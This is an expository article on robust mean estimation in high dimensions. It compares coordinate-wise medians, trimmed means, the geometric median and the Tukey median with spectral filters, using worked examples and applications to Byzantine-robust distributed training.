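# Coordinate-wise medians and spectral filters for robust mean estimation in high dimensions

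## Averaging vectors when some are corrupted

Robust mean estimation is the task of estimating a population's average from data that are partly corrupted in unpredictable ways. Measurement errors, faulty machines and deliberate sabotage can all corrupt data. Statisticians have studied the problem since the 1960s, and they solved it long ago for single numbers by using the median, the middle value of the sorted data, which barely moves when a few values are wildly wrong. Vectors with many entries proved much harder. Kamath (2025), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, recounts that every method known before 2016 either took time exponential in the number of entries or had an error that grew with that number. In 2016 two groups of computer scientists published fast algorithms whose error depends on the number of entries barely or not at all. Many of their successors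 are spectral filters, which look for directions in which the data are suspiciously spread out and discard the vectors far out along them. The older and simpler method is to take the median of each entry separately. The choice between the two matters a good deal in machine learning, where vectors can have millions or billions of entries.

The data start as n independent draws from a population with unknown mean μ, each a vector of d numbers, or entries. An adversary then replaces up to a fraction ε of the vectors with others of its choice. The replacements are called outliers, and the remaining original vectors are called inliers. An estimator takes all n vectors, without labels marking the outliers, and returns a single vector. Its error is the Euclidean distance from that vector to μ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries.

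A single corrupted vector can move the ordinary average arbitrarily far, even when each vector is just one number. The values 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 have an average of 5.0. Changing the last to 5,000 raises the average to about 1,004, while the median stays at 5.0. An adversary can also move the average to any target t by replacing the last value with 5t minus the sum of the other four. For example, −369.8 makes the average exactly −70. With a larger n, one outlier can still do this, but it has to be larger.

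### Variance along a direction

Outliers in many dimensions are hard to detect one entry at a time, but the covariance matrix can reveal them. Suppose we subtract the mean of a set of d-dimensional vectors from each vector. The inner product of each difference with a vector v of length 1 gives a position along the direction v, and the average of the squared positions is the variance along v. The covariance matrix Σ is the d by d matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the product of the i-th and j-th entries of each difference, averaged over all the differences. The variance along v equals vᵀΣv, so Σ determines the variance in every direction. The largest variance along any direction is the top eigenvalue of Σ, and the direction that attains it is the top eigenvector.

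For example, the points (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have mean (0, 0). Their variance along each axis is (4 + 4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2.5. Along the diagonal through (2, 2), their positions are 2√2, −2√2, 0 and 0, so the variance is 4. Along the other diagonal it is 1. The top eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is therefore 4, and its eigenvector is (1, 1)/√2, a direction that can't be found from the variances along the axes alone.

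Honest vectors have *unit variance* when their population variance in every direction is 1, and *bounded covariance* when it is at most a fixed value, here 1.

### Sampling error and bias

Even without an adversary, an estimate has sampling error, because n draws never reproduce the population exactly. For vectors with unit variance in each entry, the average of n independent draws has variance 1/n in each entry. Summing over the d entries gives an expected squared distance to μ of d/n, so the distance is about √(d/n). No estimator can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

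Corruption adds a second error, the bias, which is the part the outliers contribute to the distance between the estimate and the mean of the honest vectors. The total error is at most the sum of the sampling error and the bias. For the median of single numbers from a Gaussian population with variance 1, Kamath gives a total error of order 1/√n + ε, where the first term is the sampling error and the second is the bias. More data shrinks the sampling error towards zero, but past a certain point it does not reduce the bias.

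### What the adversary may do

Peter Huber proposed the oldest model of corruption in 1964. Each vector comes from the uncorrupted population with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε from another distribution, which an adversary chooses before the data are drawn. This adversary can only add vectors. In the strong contamination model, which the survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) adopts, the adversary inspects all n uncorrupted draws, then replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary vectors. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) instead uses "strong contamination" for an adversary who sees the data but can only add to them, so comparing guarantees requires checking which definition each paper uses.

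An adversary can bias the average just by deleting data. Suppose the honest values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the adversary deletes the largest tenth of them. The average of the rest is −0.195, even though the data contain no outliers. In *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019) identify this as the difficulty of the stronger model, because the surviving honest vectors are a biased selection and the adversary can choose the deletions to offset other traces that the outliers leave.

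Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that an algorithm that withstands an adversary who chooses corruptions without seeing the data can also withstand the matching adversary who looks first. It does so by running on a random subsample of a larger dataset. Their bound on the size of that dataset grows with the fourth power of the original n, so an algorithm that needs 100 vectors would need 100 million, before any further factors. Some increase is unavoidable, since testing the mean of a Gaussian can take on the order of n^(4/3) vectors against an adversary who looks before adding outliers, when n suffice against one who does not. Someone with a fixed and modest number of vectors therefore gains little from the equivalence and does better to assume that the adversary sees the data.

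### The smallest achievable bias

No estimator can remove the bias entirely, because the same data could be population A plus some outliers or population B plus different outliers. The estimator returns the same vector in both cases, so in one of them its error is at least half the distance between the two means. How far apart the means can be depends on what one assumes about the honest vectors. Without any assumption, the distance has no limit, because a population may have a fraction ε of its weight arbitrarily far from the rest, and an adversary who deletes that fraction hides its contribution to the mean.

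Three assumptions are standard, and a single direction is enough to compare them. In each case below, the adversary only adds outliers, and ε = 0.1.

Two Gaussian distributions with variance 1 and means −α and α overlap almost everywhere when α is small, so an adversary can add points to each until the two distributions match. Diakonikolas and colleagues showed that this works for α up to about √(π/2)·ε (1.25ε) when ε is small. For ε = 0.1, solving their equation gives a limit of 0.14. If the adversary can also delete points, the limit roughly doubles, to 0.25. In both cases the bias is of order ε.

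*Sub-Gaussian data* have tails that thin out at least as fast as a bell curve's, but their shape is otherwise unrestricted. Suppose the full data set, outliers included, forms a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The outliers could be the right-hand tenth of the curve, which would make the honest mean −0.195, or equally the left-hand tenth, which would make it 0.195. A tail containing a fraction ε of the data lies about √log(1/ε) standard deviations out, so removing it shifts the mean by order ε√log(1/ε). This ambiguity disappears if the honest data are known to be Gaussian, because a bell curve with a missing tail is not Gaussian.

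*Bounded covariance.* Suppose 80% of the values are 0, 10% are 3.18 and 10% are −3.18. The honest values have variance 1 whichever nonzero group consists of outliers, but their mean is 0.35 if the negative group does and −0.35 if the positive group does. This example is a symmetric version of a construction in *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (Chen, Sridharan and Steurer, 2024). With a variance of 1, a fraction ε of the honest values can lie as far out as about 1/√ε, which shifts the mean by ε times that distance, or √ε. The full expression for the shift is √(ε/(1 − 2ε)), which grows without limit as ε approaches one half. At one half, the outliers can imitate a second population of the same kind, and it is impossible to determine from the data which half is honest.

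| Assumption on the honest vectors | Order of the smallest bias | Limit from the example, ε = 0.1 | Same limit, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, unit variance | ε | 0.14 | 0.013 |
| Sub-Gaussian | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.195 | 0.027 |
| Bounded covariance | √ε | 0.35 | 0.10 |

The choice of assumption matters more when corruption is rare. At ε = 0.1, the bias under the weakest assumption is two and a half times that under the strongest, and at ε = 0.01 it is about eight times.

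None of these limits contains d. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2019), in *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics*, give an argument that explains why and also shows that the limits are attainable up to constants. If two populations can both account for the data, they overlap so much that deleting a small fraction from each leaves the same remainder. Suppose that such a deletion can move the mean of a permitted population by at most ρ. Both means then lie within ρ of the mean of the remainder, and so within 2ρ of each other. Bounded variance caps ρ at order √ε, and it does so along every direction separately, including the one that joins the two means. However many entries the vectors have, the contest takes place on that one line. (The property that a small deletion barely moves the mean returns, with a condition on the variance added, as the stability on which spectral filters rely.)

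An estimator with the smallest possible bias may be slow to compute. For Gaussian data under strong contamination, a bias of order ε is possible, but *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that every polynomial-time algorithm has a bias of at least order ε√log(1/ε). Under Huber's model, the paper achieves order ε in almost linear time. At ε = 0.1 the extra factor is about 1.5, so in practice this gap matters little compared with any growth in bias with d.

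### Distributed training and a running example

The same task arises in every round of distributed training, in which many computers train one machine-learning model together. A server sends the model's current parameters to n workers. Each worker computes an update from its own data, usually a gradient, which is a vector whose d entries give the slope of the model's error in each of the d parameters. The server combines the n updates into one with an aggregation rule, uses the result to change the parameters, and starts the next round. The classical aggregation rule is the average. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) notes that a single "Byzantine" worker, one that may send anything, can then corrupt the result arbitrarily.

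The assumptions carry over fairly well. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) assumes that honest workers' gradients are independent, correct on average and of bounded variance, which is closer to assuming bounded covariance than a Gaussian distribution. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) assumes that the attackers know the whole system and can collude. An attacker who controls a fixed set of workers cannot choose which other updates go missing, so the strong model overstates the attacker's power here. However, real honest updates differ from one another more than draws from a single population would.

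As a running example, take d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1, with honest vectors of unit variance. Each of the million entries contributes about 1 to the squared distance between an honest vector and μ, so every honest vector lies about √d = 1,000 away from μ. Outliers can sit at the same distance without standing out. If they all lie in the same direction from μ, they shift the average by 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. Diakonikolas and colleagues' 2019 paper describes this ε√d error as possible even after the obvious outliers have been removed. The bias of the coordinate-wise median can also grow with √d. By contrast, the limits in the table are between 0.14 and 0.35.

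The sampling error is large for vectors this long. With 1,000 vectors √(d/n) is about 32, with 10,000 it is 10, and with a million it is still 1. It falls to 0.35, the bias limit for bounded covariance, only at 8 million vectors. Chen and colleagues prove that their algorithm has a total error of order √(ε/(1 − 2ε)) + √(d/n), provided n is at least of order d log d. For a million entries, that is about 14 million vectors, ignoring constant factors.

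## Medians and trimmed means taken one coordinate at a time

The simplest way to extend the median to vectors is to apply it to each entry separately. For each entry, the coordinate-wise median is the middle of the n sorted values, or the average of the middle two if n is even. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean instead drops a fixed share β of the values at each end of the sorted list and averages the rest. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) have the coordinate-wise median (0, 0, 0) and the average (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). This median lies outside the triangle whose corners are the three vectors.

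Both procedures take little computation. An algorithm can find the median of n numbers in time proportional to n, so d entries take time proportional to nd, the same order as for the average. With 1,000 vectors of a million entries each, that means reading a billion numbers. Both procedures handle each entry separately, so a server can divide the entries among machines or load them a slice at a time. Unlike the median, the trimmed mean has a setting, β, which must be at least ε. Otherwise some outliers remain after trimming, and the adversary can put those arbitrarily far away.

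*Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) describes both procedures as fast and conceptually simple, but with an error whose dependence on d is not optimal. This is because they treat each coordinate as a separate problem, while the adversary can use the same outliers against all coordinates at once.

### The shift in one entry

Take one entry whose honest values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that n is large enough for sampling error not to matter. Under Huber's model, outliers make up a fraction ε of the data. They push the median up the most when they all lie above it. The half of the data below the median b then consists entirely of honest values. If Φ(b) is the fraction of the bell curve below b, this means that

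(1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2, and so b = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))).

For ε = 0.1, Φ(b) is 0.556 and b is 0.14. How far the outliers lie above the median makes no difference, so outliers at 0.15 have the same effect as outliers at 15 million.

Loh (2025) gives this derivation in *Short course on robust statistics*. For Gaussian data, the shift is the smallest bias any estimator can achieve in a single coordinate. Chen (1998), in *A note on bias robustness of the median*, proved that the median is also optimal when the uncontaminated data follow any other symmetric distribution with a single peak, among estimators that shift by c when c is added to every data point. A better one-dimensional estimator would therefore not stop the error from growing with d.

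Raising a single value never lowers the trimmed mean, so outliers raise it most when they are far above the other data. With β = ε = 0.1, the upper cut removes exactly these outliers, and the lower cut removes another tenth of the data, which is 11.1% of the honest values. The remaining values follow a bell curve without its tail below −1.22, so the outliers raise the estimate to 0.21 even though they are all removed.

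Heavier trimming reduces this shift but increases the sampling error. The shift is 0.16 at β = 0.2, and as β approaches one half the trimmed mean becomes the median, whose shift is 0.14. By the variance formula in Loh's notes, the median of Gaussian data has π/2 times the variance of the average, so its sampling error is about 25% larger.

### Adding the shifts over a million entries

If the median is off by 0.14 in each of d entries, the squared errors add up to 0.14² × d, so the median vector is 0.14√d from the true mean. For the running example, with d = 1,000,000, this bias is 140. The trimmed mean with β = 0.1 has a bias of 0.21√d, or 213. The smallest achievable bias for the whole vector is still only 0.14. Diakonikolas and colleagues also give a bias of order ε√d for any method that estimates the mean of a Gaussian one coordinate at a time.

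An adversary who can also delete honest vectors gains little here. In a single entry, deleting low values while adding high ones would raise the median's shift from 0.14 to 0.25. But a vector that is low in one entry is about equally likely to be high or low in another, so no choice of deletions works for all entries together. If the entries are independent, deletions add less than 1 to the total of 140.

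Discarding vectors that lie unusually far from the others does not prevent this. Suppose the honest mean is 0 and every outlier has the value 1 in every entry. Each outlier then lies 1,000 from the mean, like a typical honest vector. *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions via ℓ0 Minimization* (Liu, Deshmukh and Veeravalli, 2020) illustrates the same geometry with two clusters of outliers at distance √d. The outliers' individual entries also look normal, since about a third of honest values are at least 1 away from the mean. Because 1 is greater than 0.14, the median still shifts by the full 140.

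These outliers move the ordinary average by only 100. They move the trimmed mean by 125, because they lie inside its upper cut at 1.22 and make up an eighth of the values that remain. So both robust procedures do worse than the average against this attack. Their advantage is that no outliers can move the median by more than about 140 or the trimmed mean by more than about 213, whereas outliers can move the average any distance. But Kamath points out that a check on length also limits how far the average can move, and that this limit is of the same order as the coordinate-wise median's.

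The adversary can even use outliers that are much shorter than the honest vectors. An outlier with 0.15 in every entry lies only 150 from the mean. Such outliers shift the average by only 15 but still shift the median by 140.

To keep the outliers from being spotted as duplicates, the adversary can draw each entry at random from the values 0.5 and 1.32. Their typical length is still 1,000, and the median's shift is unchanged. The outliers are easier to detect because they are all displaced from the mean in roughly the same direction. Along the diagonal direction (1, …, 1)/√d, an outlier made of ones lies 1,000 units from the mean, while the uncorrupted vectors have a standard deviation of 1. A spectral filter searches for such directions, which keeps its bias from growing with d.

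### Bounded variance, skewed entries and sparse entries

If the honest vectors only have bounded covariance, the loss is larger, because an adversary can reproduce the earlier example for that assumption in every entry at once. Suppose each entry of an honest vector is 3.18 with probability 1/9 and 0 otherwise, independently of the other entries. The honest vectors then have variance 1 in every direction and a mean of 0.35 in every entry. Suppose also that every entry of each outlier is −3.18. The coordinate-wise median is 0 in every entry, and so is the trimmed mean with β = 0.1, because trimming removes all the nonzero values. Both miss the honest mean by 0.35√d, or about 350.

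For general ε the error per entry is of order √ε, so the total error is of order √(εd). *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites √(εd) as a lower bound for the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median. Diakonikolas and Kane note that the trimmed mean's error along any single direction is at most of order √ε, so its total error over d entries is at most of order √(εd), the same order as the lower bound.

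The median can do much worse. In the example above, eight ninths of the honest values are 0, so the median is 0 even with no attacker present, and detecting every outlier would still leave its error at 350. The error comes from skewness, which makes the median differ from the mean. Bounded variance guarantees only that this gap is at most one standard deviation, which over a million entries allows an error of 1,000 at ε = 0. Zhu and colleagues' comparison table lists a rate of order √(εd) for the median under bounded covariance, but this can hold only if skewness is also limited.

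Ordinary skewed distributions produce large errors even without corruption. For example, the exponential distribution, which describes waiting times, has a mean of 1 and a median of 0.69 when its standard deviation is 1. If all million entries follow it, the median is off by 307, more than twice the error that 10% of outliers cause with a bell curve. The trimmed mean with β = 0.1 is off by 169. Chen's paper also shows that without symmetry the median is no longer optimal even in a single entry.

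Sparse entries are the extreme case, because if more than half of the vectors have a zero in some entry, the median of that entry is exactly zero, whatever the other vectors contain. In a language model, the parameters that represent a rare word may receive a nonzero gradient only from the few workers whose data contain that word. A server that takes medians would then never train those parameters. Adding more workers of the same kind does not help, and the error does not average out over rounds, because it has the same cause in each one.

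The error shrinks if each worker averages over more data before sending its update, because averages follow a bell curve more closely than the individual values do. If each entry of an update is the average of 100 exponential values, rescaled to variance 1, the gap between mean and median falls from 0.31 to 0.033, and the total error falls from 307 to about 33.

### Effective rank

The figure of 0.14√d assumes that every entry has variance 1. For Gaussian data, the median of an entry with standard deviation σ shifts by 0.14σ. Summing the squared shifts and taking the square root gives a bias of 0.14 times the square root of the total variance, which is the sum of the entries' variances. The dimension d affects the bias only through that sum. Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016) proved a bound of this form in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, in which the squared error is at most a constant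 times ε² times the total variance. The bound holds for medians taken along any set of d perpendicular directions, so rotating the data first brings no general improvement.

The smallest achievable bias depends on the top eigenvalue of the covariance matrix rather than on the total variance. Against the best possible estimator, an adversary does the most damage by attacking along the direction of largest variance, which produces a bias of about 0.14 times the square root of the top eigenvalue. The bias of the coordinate-wise median is larger by a factor of √r, where r is the total variance divided by the top eigenvalue. This r is called the effective rank, and it measures how many directions carry real variation.

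In the running example the entries are independent and equally variable, so the effective rank is a million and the factor is 1,000. If the variances of the million entries were instead 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, they would add up to 14.4, and the median's bias would be 0.53 instead of 140, less than four times the minimum. If all million entries were copies of one number with variance 1, the median's bias would again be 140, but the top eigenvalue would be a million, so no estimator could do better. In both cases a more elaborate method would gain little or nothing, even though d is the same as in the running example. Anyone choosing between the methods should therefore try to estimate the effective rank, since the number of parameters can be a very poor guide to it.

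### When single entries are what matters

The coordinate-wise median is a good choice for users who need every entry to be accurate on its own and do not care about the combined distance, such as a survey organisation that estimates a thousand unrelated averages from the same respondents. If the honest values follow bell curves, the median is within about 0.14 standard deviations of the true mean in every entry, however many entries there are. Diakonikolas and Kane likewise say that it suffices when only the largest error in any entry matters. It also needs few vectors. In Lai and colleagues' analysis, about (log d)/a² vectors, up to a constant, are enough to bring the sampling error of every entry's median below a times the standard deviation. For a million entries and a = 0.1, that is about 1,400 vectors, up to the same constant.

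Model training is usually not such a case. The server moves the parameters against the estimated gradient. If the estimate's error vector is longer than the true gradient, this step can increase the loss even though each entry of the estimate is only slightly wrong.

The coordinate-wise median can still be a useful first step. Lai and colleagues use it as the centre of a ball, then discard or down-weight vectors far outside the ball before they analyse the rest. An error of 140 does little harm when the honest vectors lie 1,000 from the mean. Liu and colleagues suggest starting their iterative method from either the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median.

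### Error rates in distributed training

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed both procedures as aggregation rules. In their setting, n workers hold s training examples each and send the average gradient over those examples, while a fraction ε of the workers may send anything. The main results concern strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere and have a single minimum. After enough rounds, the distance between the trained parameters and the minimum is of the following order, apart from logarithms and factors that depend on d:

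| Aggregation rule | Order of the error | Condition on the gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | ε/√s + 1/√(ns) + 1/s | limited skewness |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | ε/√s + 1/√(ns) | thin (sub-exponential) tails |

Averaging over s examples reduces the noise in each update to order 1/√s, and the outliers can shift the result by about ε times that noise. The term 1/√(ns) is the sampling error from all ns examples. The median's extra 1/s term comes from skewness, so it remains when there are no attackers and does not shrink as more workers join. This term is no larger than the sampling error once each worker holds at least as many examples as there are workers. Yin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on ε/√s + 1/√(ns), so they call the rates order-optimal.

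That description leaves d out. In the full theorem for the median, the sampling term is √(d/(ns)), and all three terms are multiplied by V, the square root of the total variance of the gradient on one example. In the paper's linear regression example, V grows like √d. The outliers' contribution is then ε√(d/s), against ε/√s in the lower bound, so it is again too large by a factor of √d, as is the sampling term. For the trimmed mean, the theorem has a factor of d in front of both terms. One √d comes from adding up the entries, and the other seems to come from the proof, which has to cover all parameter values at once because training uses the same data in every round. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their dependence on d may not be optimal. Zhu and colleagues trace the problem to the aggregation rules themselves and replace them with filters and related estimators.

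The two papers also differ in how the error grows with ε. Yin and colleagues get an error term of ε√(d/s), because limited skewness and averaging make each update nearly Gaussian. Zhu and colleagues assume only bounded covariance and get √(εd/s), which is about three times as large at ε = 0.1.

The median theorem also requires ε + √(d log(·)/(n(1 − ε))), plus a term for skewness, to stay below one half, where the logarithm contains n, s and properties of the model. With d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1, this requires about 7 million workers even if the logarithm is ignored. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing when there are far fewer workers than parameters.

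In practice the median can do well outside the range of the theorem. Yin and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on MNIST's 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, divided among 40 workers. Two of the workers had false labels, with each digit y changed to 9 − y. Averaging the workers' gradients gave a test accuracy of 88.0% without the false labels and 76.8% with them. With the false labels, the median gave 87.2% and the trimmed mean 86.9%. Such a model has nearly 8,000 parameters, about 200 times the number of workers. But the two corrupted workers computed their gradients correctly from wrong labels and made no attempt to exploit the median, so the experiment is evidence about faulty data but only weak evidence about an attacker who places the outliers deliberately.

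### The geometric median

The coordinate-wise median depends on the choice of axes, which might seem to explain why it fails. The geometric median, the point with the smallest sum of Euclidean distances to all the vectors, does not depend on the axes. It is quick to compute, and in one dimension it is the ordinary median.

Its weakness is easiest to see by treating the vectors as weights that pull on the estimate. Moving the estimate slightly changes its distance to a vector at a rate that depends only on the direction of the vector, so every vector pulls with the same force, near or far. At the geometric median these forces cancel. Suppose all the outliers lie in one direction from the honest mean, and the estimate has moved a distance t towards them. The outliers pull it onwards with a combined force of ε. An honest vector lies about √d from the mean, almost entirely at right angles to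 the line of the attack. Only a small part of its pull, t/√(t² + d), points back towards the mean. The forces balance when

(1 − ε) · t/√(t² + d) = ε, and so t = ε√d/√(1 − 2ε).

For the running example, t is 112. Lai and colleagues used a similar arrangement to prove that the error is at least of order ε√d, with outliers on a single axis along which the honest data do not vary. The outliers made of ones also reach 112, so checking length helps no more than before.

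The geometric median's error also depends on total variance. *The Geometric Median and Applications to Robust Mean Estimation* (2023) bounds its sampling error with k vectors by a constant times √(total variance/k), plus smaller terms. *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces* (2013) applies the geometric median to averages of groups of vectors and obtains a bound that contains total variance but not d, so it remains meaningful even when the vectors have infinitely many entries. These results support using the geometric median for heavy-tailed data of low effective rank, but they do not remove the factor of √d when all directions vary equally.

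### The Tukey median

The Tukey median does remove it. The Tukey depth of a point is the smallest fraction of the data that lies on one side of a hyperplane through that point, and the Tukey median is the point with the greatest depth. In one dimension, it is again the ordinary median.

The attack with outliers made of ones shows why the Tukey median works. Any cut through the honest mean has at least half of the honest vectors on each side, so the mean has a depth of at least 0.45. The attack moves the coordinate-wise median 140 units along the diagonal. A cut through that point, perpendicular to the diagonal, leaves nearly all the honest vectors on one side, because their standard deviation in that direction is only 1. The other side holds only the outliers, so the point's depth is about 0.1 and the Tukey median cannot be near it.

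*The Influence Function and Maximum Bias of Tukey's Median* (Chen and Tyler, 2002) derives the exact worst-case bias of the Tukey median under Huber's model. For Gaussian vectors it is √λ₁ · Φ⁻¹((1 + ε)/(2(1 − ε))), where λ₁ is the top eigenvalue of the covariance. In the running example this is 0.28 for any d, twice the smallest achievable bias. The worst case occurs when all the outliers lie at a single point 0.28 from the mean, which moves the Tukey median to that point. If they lie further out, it moves only 0.14.

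The table compares the biases for d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1, with Gaussian honest vectors and enough data to ignore sampling error.

| Estimator | Every outlier entry equal to 1 | Most harmful outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 100 | unlimited |
| Geometric median | 112 | 112 |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean, β = 0.1 | 125 | 213 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 140 | 140 |
| Tukey median | 0.14 | 0.28 |

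The Tukey median tolerates fewer outliers than the coordinate-wise median, whose bias stays finite up to ε = 1/2. Chen and Tyler put the Tukey median's limit at 1/3 under Huber's model, and the guarantee that Kamath quotes for strong contamination requires ε below 1/4. Computing time is the decisive obstacle, because the definition involves every direction in space. Finding the deepest point is NP-hard in general, so a fast algorithm for it would also solve many problems for which nobody has found one. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a related method that estimates the mean along a finite grid of directions and combines the results, but the number of directions grows exponentially with d. If it only doubled with each added entry, vectors with 100 entries would need about 10³⁰ directions. The known shortcuts for approximating the Tukey median become less accurate as d grows.

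## How a spectral filter finds and removes outliers

The Tukey median is accurate but slow because it takes every direction into account. A spectral filter examines only the direction in which the vectors are most spread out, removes some vectors, and repeats the process. This works because outliers cannot move the average far along a direction without also spreading the data out along it.

### How a shift in the average raises the variance

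Suppose outliers make up a fraction ε of the vectors and move the average by s along some direction. The outliers' average must then be s/ε from the honest mean along that direction. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so the outliers add at least ε × (s/ε)² = s²/ε to the mean squared distance from the honest mean along that direction. Diakonikolas and Kane derive their algorithms from this fact.

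The calculation measures positions from the honest mean. The variance measures them from the average of all the vectors, which makes it slightly smaller. If the honest vectors have variance 1 and the outliers all sit at one point, the variance along the line from the honest mean to that point is exactly

(1 − ε)(1 + s²/ε).

In the running example, the outliers made of ones, which move the average by 100, raise the variance along the diagonal from 1 to 0.9 × 100,001, or about 90,000. The variance of each entry falls slightly, from 1 to 0.99, so checking the variances one entry at a time would not reveal the outliers. The other attacks on the median also stand out along the diagonal. Outliers with 0.15 in every entry give a variance of about 2,000, and those that mix entries of 0.5 and 1.32 give about 74,500.

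The table applies the formula to tighter and tighter attacks with ε = 0.1.

| Shift of the average | Distance of the outliers from the honest mean | Variance along that line |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 90,001 |
| 15 | 150 | 2,026 |
| 1 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 0.35 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.99 |

The variance returns to 1 at a shift of about 0.105. With unlimited data, someone who knows that the honest variance is 1 could therefore detect any larger shift caused by added outliers. This limit does not depend on the number of entries.

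This test misses some outliers, but they do little harm. Suppose that 10 million of 100 million vectors are outliers, each 1,000 from the honest mean in its own random direction. They look just like honest vectors, so no algorithm could pick them out. But their effects nearly cancel, so they move the average by only about 0.03. Diakonikolas and Kane conclude that an algorithm need only find outliers that lie in roughly the same direction from the honest mean.

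### Stability

An adversary who can delete honest vectors can hide part of the variance that outliers add. If the honest positions along a line follow a bell curve with variance 1, deleting the 10% furthest from the centre lowers their variance to 0.62. The adversary can then add outliers until the variance is back at 1. Deleting 10% from one side only, as in the earlier example, moves the honest average by 0.195. Filters rely on a property of the honest data that limits how much deletions can change the variance and the average.

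In Diakonikolas and Kane's definition, a set of honest vectors with population mean μ is (ε, δ)-stable if two conditions hold for every vector v of length 1 and every subset that keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of the set:

- the average of v·(x − μ) over the subset lies between −δ and δ;
- the average of (v·(x − μ))² over the subset differs from 1 by at most δ²/ε.

Both limits use the same δ because a fraction ε of the vectors at a distance δ/ε contributes δ to the mean and δ²/ε to the mean square. For a very large Gaussian sample and ε = 0.1, the first condition requires δ to be at least 0.195 and the second at least 0.194, so δ = 0.195 satisfies both.

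In general, δ has the same order as the smallest achievable bias under strong contamination, which is ε√log(1/ε) for sub-Gaussian data and √ε for data with bounded covariance. With bounded covariance, δ²/ε is a constant, so the second condition only requires the variance to stay below a fixed value. A very long uncorrupted vector can still push the variance above that value, but the analysis can count a few such vectors as outliers.

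Nobody can check stability on corrupted data, because it is a property of the uncorrupted vectors alone and nobody knows which ones those are. It has to follow from assumptions about the population and from having enough vectors.

### A small top eigenvalue certifies the average

Stability leads to a test that uses only the corrupted data. Suppose the honest set is (ε, δ)-stable, the adversary has replaced a fraction ε of it, and the top eigenvalue of the corrupted set's covariance matrix is at most 1 + λ. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that the average of the corrupted set then lies within a constant times δ + √(ελ) of μ.

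For the proof, let D be the distance between the average of the surviving honest vectors and the average of the outliers. Along the line that joins these two averages, the variance of the whole set is the sum of

- (1 − ε) times the variance of the survivors,
- ε times the variance of the outliers, and
- ε(1 − ε)D², which comes from the gap between the groups.

The sum is at most 1 + λ. The outliers' variance is at least zero, and stability keeps the survivors' variance above roughly 1 − δ²/ε. Therefore

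ε(1 − ε)D² ≤ 1 + λ − (1 − ε)(1 − δ²/ε),

and D is at most of order δ/ε + √(λ/ε). The average of the whole set lies εD from the survivors' average, which stability places within δ of μ. Adding the two distances gives the result. The proof uses the variance along a single line, but nobody knows in advance which line that is. A limit on the top eigenvalue covers them all.

For a very large Gaussian sample with ε = 0.1, the survivors' variance is at least 0.62 in every direction. With this value, the inequality limits the error to 0.42 if the top eigenvalue is 1, 0.60 if it is 2, and about 100 if it is 90,001. These limits hold for any d. If the honest vectors have a top eigenvalue other than 1, the limits scale with its square root.

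The average can be accurate even when the top eigenvalue is large. An adversary can place two outliers equally far from the mean on opposite sides, which can raise the variance by any amount without moving the average.

The certificate reduces the task to finding a large subset of the vectors, or a suitable set of weights, whose covariance has a small top eigenvalue. The surviving honest vectors always form such a subset. Trying all subsets would take exponential time, but the filter finds a good one quickly.

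### The algorithm

Diakonikolas and Kane describe a version of the filter that needs no assumption beyond stability:

1. Compute the average of the vectors that remain.
2. Find the top eigenvalue and top eigenvector v of their covariance matrix.
3. If the top eigenvalue is below a threshold somewhat above the honest variance, stop and return the average.
4. Otherwise, give each vector a score, the square of its distance from the average along v.
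5. Keep the scores of the highest-scoring fraction ε of the vectors, and set all other scores to zero.
6. Remove each vector with a probability equal to its score divided by the highest score, then return to step 1.

When every coordinate of each outlier is 1, the first average lies 100 along the diagonal. Relative to this average, the honest vectors are at about −100 and score about 10,000 each, while the outliers are at 900 and score 810,000. The outliers are the highest-scoring tenth and all share the highest score, so step 6 removes all of them and no honest vectors. In the second round, the top eigenvalue is about 1, and the filter returns the average of the honest vectors. This estimate has zero bias, compared with 140 for the coordinate-wise median.

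An adversary who knows the threshold can do better by staying just below it. If the threshold is slightly above 2, a cluster 3.5 from the honest mean survives and leaves a bias of 0.35.

### Why the outliers lose more than the honest vectors

Honest vectors sometimes lie far out along v too, so the filter will remove some of them. The proof has to show that, on average, the filter removes at least as many outliers as honest vectors.

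Suppose the variance along v is 1 + λ. The scores in step 4 add up to n(1 + λ), where n is the number of vectors that remain. Per vector, the honest vectors contribute their own variance, which is at most 1 + δ²/ε, plus the squared distance between their average and the overall average. By the certificate, that squared distance is of order δ² + ελ, which is a small part of λ when ε is small, so most of the excess λn must come from the outliers. Once λ exceeds 8δ²/ε, the outliers contribute at least 2λn/3 to the total score, which is more than 5nδ²/ε.

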